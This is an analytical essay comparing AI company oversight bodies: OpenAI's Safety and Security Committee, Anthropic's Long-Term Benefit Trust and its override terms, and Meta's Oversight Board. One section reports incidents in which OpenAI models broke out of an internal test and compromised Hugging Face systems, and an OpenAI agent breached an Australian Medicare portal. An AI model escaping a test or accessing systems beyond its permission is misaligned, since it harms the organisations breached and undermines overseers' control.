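The SSC's approval of GPT-6 Astra is also harder to judge than it needed to be because OpenAI did not set a standard in advance. Its Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify safeguards for "Critical" models before the company had one. When Not For Private Gain wrote in September, OpenAI had already given Astra that rating and promised an update, but had not yet published it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, but readers could not tell whether these were what the company would have required before it had a product waiting for release.

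### What did the committee know about the 2026 incidents?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Five weeks later it published a much longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

That account discloses that an internal team had noticed some of the behavior in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The company calls the episode a "warning shot" and promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The account does not mention the SSC, although OpenAI had said in July that the committee would oversee the investigation, according to Not For Private Gain. Outsiders do not know whether anyone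 had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

The omission matters because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. People usually describe the SSC's power as covering releases. The memorandum refers more broadly to practices in "model development and deployment", so the committee could arguably have demanded a halt to the tests. Whether it had that power depends on the unpublished contract.

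Its chair, Kolter, also has a limited right to information. He receives the safety information that goes to the company's board, but the memorandum does not guarantee that he will hear anything managers don't tell the board. The people handling the July outage had not understood the May warnings, so the SSC probably hadn't either. Minutes of its June meetings might therefore have recorded little of note, which would have been useful to know.

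Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that, in a second incident, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. OpenAI either failed to recognize the breach for weeks or recognized it and waited to tell the government. An outsider who knows only the dates cannot tell whether the SSC knew and was party to the delay, or was overseeing safety without hearing about a breach of a foreign government's system.

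A reorganization and dismissals affected staff who might have told the committee more. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Three months earlier, Kolter had named that team in court when he said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter to the SSC, Korbak and colleagues say they acted within OpenAI's policies at the time. Whether or not they did, a committee overseeing an investigation would presumably want to know why people who had worked on it were leaving.

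The SSC may not have had anyone to investigate for it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description of the body that holds the veto, though he was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely.

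*OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. Either could ask what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew and when, though neither has to publish the reply.

### The SSC compared with other companies' reviewers

| What can be open or closed | What is public about the SSC | What is not |
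|---|---|---|
| Membership | The names of those who join it | How members with seats on both boards handle conflicts |
| Rules and powers | The California memorandum and Delaware's conditions | The 2024 consent and the approval contract |
| Evidence received | Company leaders brief it before major releases | What it saw on any one model, and when it heard of incidents |
| Deliberation | Nothing known | Arguments, votes and any dissents |
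| Decisions with reasons | Two formal requests for delay | Which models, when and why |
| What the company did next | Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back | What changed before the delayed models came out |

Some other companies leave the equivalent decision to their own managers. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sends plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's framework from the same month gives the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates. Both companies have published something about rules and powers, but they describe internal oversight, while the SSC at least has some members whom the company's chief executive does not employ.

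Most of what outsiders know about the DSB, the review body that Microsoft shared with OpenAI, also came out at the trial. Campbell, a witness, testified that one model at issue had not presented a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reports that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though Campbell called this a "speculative opinion". Even people who have worked close to one lab's safety process often have little basis for comparing it with another's.

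### Would a legal requirement tell outsiders more?

Fan and Nguyen propose that the law should require AI companies to have a board-level safety committee. This would have clear advantages, because a company that has made no agreement with a regulator can now usually create, weaken or abolish such a committee by a vote of its own board, and some companies may never create one.

Requiring a committee would do less for public knowledge, because the requirement mostly settles whether the committee exists and who sits on it. OpenAI already has roughly the committee that Fan and Nguyen want, backed by a legal agreement, yet the right-hand column of the table still lists many things it does not disclose.

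Audit committees are a reasonable guide to what safety committees would disclose if the law required them to report. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required listed companies to have independent audit committees. The companies must name the members, say how often the committee met, and publish a short report each year. The report tends to be formulaic, and readers learn that the committee discussed the accounts with the auditors but seldom what worried its members.

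A safety committee's report could be more informative if the law specified its contents. It could give the number of models reviewed, the number delayed and the reason for each delay in perhaps a page, and OpenAI could publish most of this without exposing a security flaw or naming a dissenter. The company must already publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission. The memorandum does not say that this report must mention the SSC, and OpenAI had not published the first one when Not For Private Gain was written. A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, might also require it to disclose some detail, since a prospectus has to describe who controls the company and what could go wrong.

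A legal requirement might help outsiders more by creating records than reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder had obtained the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. If the law required an AI company's directors to meet about safety and keep minutes, shareholders could obtain them and sue after a disaster. It would be too late to change the decisions, but directors who expect somebody to read the minutes have a reason to ask better questions.

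## Can outsiders trust Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without seeing it work?

Unlike OpenAI's SSC, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can't directly stop a release. Its trustees elect most of the company's directors, can remove them, and rely on them to run the company well. The trust may do its job well for a year and produce very little that outsiders can see, so they can hardly judge it by its decisions. They can judge it by its powers, but only if they know what those are. Until October 2026 they knew only some of them, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust.

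### How the trust works

Anthropic explained its reasons for creating the trust in September 2023. In an ordinary US corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have strong reasons to look after stockholders' money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which allows its directors to weigh the public's interests against profit. But the public cannot vote out a director who ignores those interests. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a stockholder with no interest in profit. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which now consists of a single share. That share has no claim on the company's money, but it lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors.

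The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take its trustees to court. The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust, an unusual legal form that serves a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its trustees must see that the company balances profit against its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Humanity can't sue, so someone else must be able to enforce this duty. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The trustees may one day have to displease these same people. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has an outside monitor in California's attorney general.

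Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, own no Anthropic stock, and are paid only for their time. This protects fairly well against the career concerns that make committee members timid, because management cannot refuse to reappoint a trustee. But trustees still depend on one another for reappointment every year.

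The trust comes close to being a full forum, in Bovens's sense, for Anthropic's directors. Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, judge the directors' performance, and replace those who fall short. The company can withhold some things, such as confidential customer information, and can refuse requests whose burden would far outweigh their benefit.

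Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Advance notice doesn't give the trustees a veto, so to stop a transfer they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or remove them, find replacements and hope that the new directors voted against it in time. That could take weeks. If the trustees' power over the board works, it is probably mostly because directors avoid decisions that might cost them their seats.

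Anthropic's safety policy has given the trustees a similar role. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the directors and the trustees before going ahead, and the directors had to consult the trustees before changing the policy. The trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai. These rights let the trustees learn about a dangerous release before it happens, but they can prevent it only through the directors.

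### What outsiders could find out, and when

An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. Anthropic publicly described the current version two years later. It disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It also said the required supermajority would grow over time, but did not disclose its size.

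Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, criticized this gap in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic's public statements were compatible with a powerless trust, though he did not claim to know that it was one. If a few large investors could gather the required votes, they could remove the trust whenever they wanted, but if the threshold was close to unanimity, removing it would be very hard. Anthropic had said nothing that would let a reader tell which was true.

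Part of the answer was in the charters Anthropic filed with the state of Delaware. Stein-Perlman obtained them from the state and put them in a shared online folder, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) learned about when he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to search for the charters. Willison was interested in the company's mission. The 2021 charter committed Anthropic to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit.

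But a charter can refer to other agreements that the company doesn't have to file. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by investors in preferred stock to approve certain decisions. The list of these decisions was in a secret agreement.

The 61 percent figure matters because it is just above the share of the board that the trust was meant to elect. When Anthropic announced the trust, the board had five seats, and the trust was eventually to fill three of them, or 60 percent. On the present board of seven, the trust's four directors make up 57 percent. So while this rule applied, a majority elected by the trust could not have made any of the listed decisions without winning over another director. Outsiders could read the rule, but could not know whether it covered a few financial technicalities or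 most of what a safety-minded board might want to do. Anthropic has since dropped the rule from the charter.

In early October 2026, loops still had to guess how stockholders could remove the trust. The charter had a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary stock that required the trust's own consent, so any way to override the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also mentioned a "Voting Agreement", which loops thought might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as opaque, with undisclosed terms, and able to block important company decisions. Going by the public terms, it could do so only through its directors.

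On October 26, Anthropic filed the papers for its stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "trust and founder agreements" and an investors' rights agreement among the 33 accompanying exhibits. Outsiders could therefore start to check the trust's terms against the source, more than three years after Anthropic first described the trust. Stein-Perlman and loops had been asking for this, but it seems to have happened only because securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to explain who controls it.

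### Who could overrule the trustees?

The lawyers who designed the trust described several ways to change it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act alone, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact check, gives the thresholds for overruling the trustees as of November 2024. Stockholders could do so with 85 percent of the votes, or by another route that required the support of three-quarters of the founders' voting stock, among other conditions. These figures predate the 2026 rewrite of the charter, so they are a guide to how Anthropic thought about the problem, not to the current rules.

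The listing changed who holds the votes. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give the founders voting control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the resulting share structure, which has five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds detail on most of them.

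| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
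| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The founders cast their 50.1 percent of the vote as a block, as most of them decide. If they can't reach a majority, the block splits in the same proportions as the public's votes. The block disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the founders' company. Until then, it doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own, and Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98 percent of their stock and keep control. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities.

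Under the old 85 percent threshold, this structure would have made the founders' votes necessary for any override but not sufficient. Everyone else together has at most 49.9 percent of the votes. The founders would have needed another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, and could have supplied some of those from their own Class A shares.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can actually overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock for employees that has no financial rights and almost no voting rights. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the few matters its holders can vote on.

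If this is right, Stein-Perlman was wrong to worry about outside investors, though they seemed the obvious threat in 2024. They cannot remove the trust even if all of them want to, and Amazon and Google mostly cannot vote. The trust is poorly protected, however, against the people who run Anthropic, at least if their staff agree with them.

How much the employees' role should reassure outsiders depends on whether employees would ever refuse. When OpenAI's board tried to act against the chief executive in 2023, the staff sided almost unanimously with him. Anthropic's employees may be different, since many joined because of the company's stance on safety. But they also own stock, and many will trust the founders more than the trustees, whom they probably don't know. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. This rule sensibly keeps rivals from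 having a say, but it also means that an employee who leaves for another AI company in protest can no longer vote to protect the trust.

The founders have financial interests too. Before the listing, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, each founder's Class A shares would be worth roughly $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, which weakens the financial motive but leaves each with about $4 billion.

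The trust stands to gain power over time, because its Class T stock has no expiry date, whereas the founders' control ends when enough of them have left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to KSL, the board would at that point divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for outsiders to take over. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock going away or passing to someone who isn't bound by the mission. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

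### Why secret terms are worse than secret meetings

Suppose one group of trustees would oppose nine in ten dangerous decisions, but managers could find the votes to overrule them half the time. That group would stop 45 percent of the dangerous decisions. Suppose a more timid group would oppose only five in ten, but managers could overrule it just one time in twenty. It would stop 47.5 percent. Someone who read both groups' minutes would admire the bolder trustees and prefer their trust, even though it would stop slightly fewer dangerous decisions.

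Minutes of the trustees' meetings would probably mislead an outsider who didn't know the terms on which the Trust can be overridden. The trustees know those terms, and they have little reason to start a confrontation they expect to lose. If the minutes showed three years of cordial discussion, this might mean that Anthropic had behaved well, or that the trustees had avoided disputes they thought they would lose. An outsider could not tell which without the terms. Someone who had only the terms would at least know what the trustees could have done.

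The usual reasons for secrecy also don't justify hiding the voting threshold for abolishing the trust. Keeping it confidential doesn't make trustees speak more frankly, and publishing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The large investors who might use the figure to plan a hostile campaign against the trust had presumably seen the documents when they bought their stock, so secrecy kept the terms mainly from the people the trust exists to protect.

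Anthropic has mainly defended the arrangement as an experiment. Its 2023 description called the design "a considered hypothesis" and said the company was not yet ready to present the trust as an example for others. Anthropic wanted a structure that investors could not easily undo when the stakes were high, but it also knew that new legal structures are rarely right at the first attempt. It therefore phased in the trust's power and made the override harder to use over time.

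This is a good argument for having an override. Trustees who choose their own successors could drift from the trust's purpose or become incompetent, and no one could vote them out. But the need for flexibility doesn't justify hiding its extent, and experimenters who want others to learn from the result normally publish the design first.

### Four seats, one of them empty

The trust's most visible actions are its appointments to Anthropic's board. It announced its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Two more directors joined in 2026: Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or by September 2027. When it announced Narasimhan's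 appointment on April 14, 2026, it said the majority was in place.

Outsiders still had trouble working out which directors made up this majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who pieced together the history, noticed that Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced Liddell. Kingston first inferred that the trust had elected Liddell anyway, then accepted Stein-Perlman's suggestion that Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, toward the majority. According to loops, ordinary stockholders chose both Amodeis, which by elimination makes Liddell the trust's choice. The identity of a company's directors is hardly sensitive information, and one sentence in the February announcement would have made clear who elected them.

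The trust's majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, and as of October 7 the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for at least four and a half months his side would have won any vote that split the board this way. There is no sign that such a vote took place. But the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing one person, and their failure to do so makes it hard to believe that the trust could replace several directors in an emergency.

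The trust was also short of trustees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that two of its five seats were open before Stubbs joined in October. When Anthropic asked its shareholders in September to give the founders lasting control, the trust had three members and an empty seat on the board. This may all be coincidence, and three trustees could still form an opinion of the founders' plan. That opinion would be more interesting to know than almost anything else in their minutes.

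Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members KSL names as Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust elected both, which gives the trustees a fairly direct connection to the company's safety decisions. Narasimhan has experience in the drug industry of waiting for a regulator to approve a product, but neither member is a specialist in AI. The committee is also half the size that OpenAI's SSC was in September 2024. No one from the committee has given an account comparable to Kolter's testimony about how often the SSC has delayed a model.

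The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Although the trust was designed to be independent of management, it has thus given management a role in choosing directors that it would not otherwise have had. The trustees still make the final choice for their own four seats.

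### Who the trustees are and what they say

In October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, an astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating and who advises the US government on defense technology.

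Two of the trustees who left, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had worked on AI risk for years. Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, and Christiano has since joined OpenAI's SSC. Stein-Perlman was disappointed that Anthropic had not publicized their departures more widely, and worried that people without a background in AI safety would replace them. Kingston thinks the trust now covers foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

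Some of this is unfair to the trustees. Their main task is to choose directors and notice when a company is going wrong, and Bernanke's experience running a central bank through a financial crisis is decent preparation for that. He also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superhuman AI, so he is unlikely to dismiss the subject as science fiction. But a trustee who can't judge a technical safety argument has to rely on experts, and the most convenient ones work for Anthropic. The trustees could use their right to request resources to hire independent experts, and it would be easy to disclose whether they have done so.

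A harder problem is that trustees may later work for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. In August he left it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, and he was plainly qualified for both roles. But the case for the trust depends on its members having nothing to gain from Anthropic, and a trustee who might later become an executive there has a lot to gain. Requiring trustees to wait two years before working for Anthropic would remove most of the suspicion, with few drawbacks.

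Most of the trustees' public statements appear in Anthropic's announcements of new appointments. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic quoted him as saying that much would depend on the institutions people build around AI, and that he would try to contribute "in any way I can". Anthropic added that he would help with its economic research. This might keep him well informed, but it also means he is helping people he is supposed to hold to account. Stubbs said that, "as a grandfather", he wanted AI to benefit humanity. Both men's remarks are typical of new appointees and don't reveal how either would handle a dispute.

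The company's annual review of its own mission gives the trustees a better opportunity. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely. It closes with about two pages of commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's claim to have made progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". But the trustees are adding comments to an assessment that the company designed and wrote, whereas DeepMind Health's reviewers wrote their own report.

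Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article, noted how much room the company has to decide what counts as benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit. The answer depends partly on the trust's legal powers and partly on whether the trustees would use them against founders who mostly share their goals and could perhaps overrule them.

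No one has reported a case in which the trust overruled Anthropic's management. The coverage of the listing includes no example of the trust removing a director, forcing Anthropic to reverse a decision, or openly disagreeing with management. As with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee before Kolter testified, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust is influencing the company privately or is inactive.

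Anthropic's listing makes it a little more likely that outsiders would hear about a serious clash. A US public company must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must also describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sent about it. The rule covers only directors, so a trustee who resigned for the same reason would have to decide whether to speak up and how much the trust's confidentiality terms allowed them to say.

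## How does Meta's Oversight Board combine private deliberation with published rulings?

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts stay up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and advises Meta on its content rules. It does not review AI models, but it is a useful comparison because its rules on secrecy are unusually explicit and public. Its *How We Are Governed* page links to its trust agreement, charter, bylaws and rulebook. Outsiders waited more than three years for comparable documents at Anthropic.

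The Oversight Board's charter (2023) sets out its powers, and its bylaws (2025) set out its procedures. Under these rules, the board publishes the arguments but keeps secret who made each one.

### From a fake video to a ruling

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the history of a case along with the ruling. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and another person reported it. Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer, even after both appealed, and the other person then took the case to the board.

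A committee of board members selects cases by majority vote. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), the board selected this case on May 21, 2026, took public comments for two weeks and published its decision on September 17. The process took 119 days, about a month longer than the board's 90-day target. When the board raised the case with Meta, the company decided that the video broke no rules and needed no AI label.

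Staff assign each standard case to five members chosen at random, except that at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. The names of all the board's members are public, but the board doesn't reveal which five heard a case. According to the charter, this is to protect the panelists' safety and independent judgment. But the board has about 20 members for seven regions, so a typical region has fewer than three, and someone angry about a ruling has a decent chance of guessing one panelist.

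The panel gets a statement from the person who appealed, Meta's history of the case and its reasons, and any outside research the panelists ask for. They deliberate in private, and all five must take part and vote. They try to reach consensus, but three votes are enough. They then write a draft that includes the views of anyone who disagreed.

The draft goes to the rest of the board. Any member can comment on it, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel. This is a weaker check than a vote to approve, since a ruling backed by three panelists could in principle stand even if ten of the 20 members opposed it. The full board does not review urgent cases, which a panel must finish within 30 days, or short rulings on mistakes that Meta has already admitted.

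Meta may see a ruling before publication if it contains personal information about someone who hasn't consented to its release. The company then has about three days to make changes that protect that person's privacy, and can't change anything else.

In the councillor's case, the majority ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. The board also split three ways on whether Meta would have had to remove the video as misinformation if it had not been hate speech. The majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label, one minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed it.

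The ruling doesn't name anyone or give a vote count. If all of these views came from the five-member panel, the split on misinformation must have been three to one to one, because a majority needs at least three members. But the ruling refers to majorities and minorities "of the Board", so it may also reflect the views of members who only reviewed the draft.

The Oversight Board practices rationale transparency and includes dissents in its rulings. Members agree to speak about a case only through joint statements, which must include all the views from the deliberation. Publishing dissents reduces the risk that the stated reasons are not the real ones, because a panelist who thinks the majority is hiding its motives can object in the ruling itself. It also gives readers more to judge than reasons alone would, although those are often enough to make people accept a decision.

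Meta had seven days to take the video down. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it removes them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The binding part of the ruling therefore covered one video, which together with the album containing it had drawn a little over 5,000 views. The board's recommendations about Meta's labeling rules could affect far more people. They don't bind Meta, but the company had to respond to them publicly within 60 days, by November 16.

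### Publishing the questions a company won't answer

The board can ask Meta for information but can't force it to answer. Under the bylaws, Meta may refuse if Meta itself decides that the board doesn't reasonably need the information, that providing it isn't technically feasible, that lawyer-client privilege covers it, or that there are legal, privacy or safety concerns. The board's remedy is to tell readers about the refusal.

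In its best-known ruling, on May 5, 2021, the board reviewed the decision by Facebook, as Meta was then called, to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol that January. The board upheld the suspension but faulted Facebook for making it indefinite. It also reported that Facebook had declined to answer seven of its 46 questions entirely and two in part. The unanswered questions included how Facebook's news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts and whether the company had studied the role of its design choices in the events of January 6.

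Stating how many questions Facebook did not fully answer, and what they were about, is more useful than a general complaint about poor cooperation. Readers learned that Facebook had answered about four-fifths of the questions in full, and that several of the others concerned its own product. Facebook may have had good reasons for refusing, but journalists and legislators now knew which subjects to ask about.

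The board found later that year that a count of refusals does not reveal misleading answers. Facebook had a separate system called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company removed them. Facebook did not mention the system when it referred the Trump case, and brought it up only after the board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process. It also described cross-check as covering a "small number of decisions". That October, The Verge (2021) reported from the board's first transparency report that the real scope was far wider. The board wrote in the report that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". By then a whistleblower had given the press internal documents about the system.

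Facebook asked the board for advice on cross-check in late September 2021, after those documents came out. The board answered in December 2022 with 32 recommendations. Robertson (2022), in *Meta Oversight Board demands changes to ‘cross-check’ program that protected Donald Trump*, wrote that the company had presented the system as a way to avoid the "perception of censorship", but that it amounted to special treatment for big accounts. Meta admitted to the board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. It later reported that resolution times for 90 percent of the tasks in the cross-check queues fell by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

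The board still lacks some information about cross-check. Meta removed the No Kings protest movement's Instagram account before the 2026 US midterm elections. On October 20, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said it remained unclear why cross-check had not covered the movement's accounts. They presumably raised this publicly because they had not received a satisfactory answer in private.

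### Who counts the recommendations?

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta and the board measure success differently. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of the recommendations, or about 260. The board says Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300. That figure includes recommendations adopted only in part, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), an article by two board members.

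The board's figure is the stricter one, because a company commits to very little by exploring whether something is feasible. It is also better checked. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, explains that the board's data team requires proof from Meta, reaches its own conclusion and publishes the results. However, the team relies on Meta for much of the evidence.

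Some of the data team's findings concern the effects of Meta's rule changes. The board had told Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", near the name of someone on Meta's list of dangerous people. After Meta adopted most of this advice, the team found that the daily number of posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. That suggests the new rule had an effect, though news events could also have raised the number.

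A problem can remain largely unsolved even after a recommendation is implemented. The board pressed Meta to label AI-generated content, and Meta reported that over 29 days in October 2024 people viewed more than 360 million labeled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the board, cited labeling as an example of the board's influence on the AI policy podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026).

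But the board keeps finding deceptive videos without the label they needed. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a November 2025 ruling on a doctored protest video from the Philippines, which the board let stay up but said should have had a "High-Risk" label. According to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Overturns Meta Decision, Urges Dedicated AI Rules*, the board found the same fault in March 2026 with a fake video of Haifa that had drawn more than 700,000 views, and asked for separate rules on AI content. The councillor's video was at least the third such case in under a year. In that ruling, one minority argued for removal partly because Meta does not apply many AI labels in practice.

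Elections are a similar case. In 2023 the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to report the results publicly. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had developed a framework. Sixteen months later the board's co-chairs complained that the company still had no public measure of how well its enforcement worked.

### A company that can change the rules

On January 7, 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the US and loosened its rules on hate speech. It also began to act on many types of violation only after a user reported them. Mark Zuckerberg once said the board was created because Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that critics wondered what the board was for if Meta was now making such decisions alone.

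Meta had not broken the board's rules, which require it to carry out rulings on individual posts but let it rewrite its content policies without consulting the board. The board can object afterwards, and in rulings that April it criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. The board can also measure Meta's policies against international human rights law, which Meta can't rewrite. Yoshino compares this to a court that first asks whether officials applied a statute correctly and then whether the statute is constitutional. The comparison overstates the board's power, because a court can strike down a statute, while the board can only recommend that Meta change a policy.

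The board's remit has nonetheless grown. In 2026 it began a pilot reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, and its first review of a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Meta also asked for the board's advice on expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, outside the US.

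### Money from the company it judges

Meta pays for the board through a trust and appoints the trustees, but it can't take back money already in the trust. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, and members' pay does not depend on how they rule. Meta can't amend the bylaws to reduce the board's powers without the consent of two-thirds of the members.

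These protections are strong, but they do not cover money Meta has yet to pay. Facebook initially put $130 million into the trust, according to Lawfare, and its contributions have since passed $280 million, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts, and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

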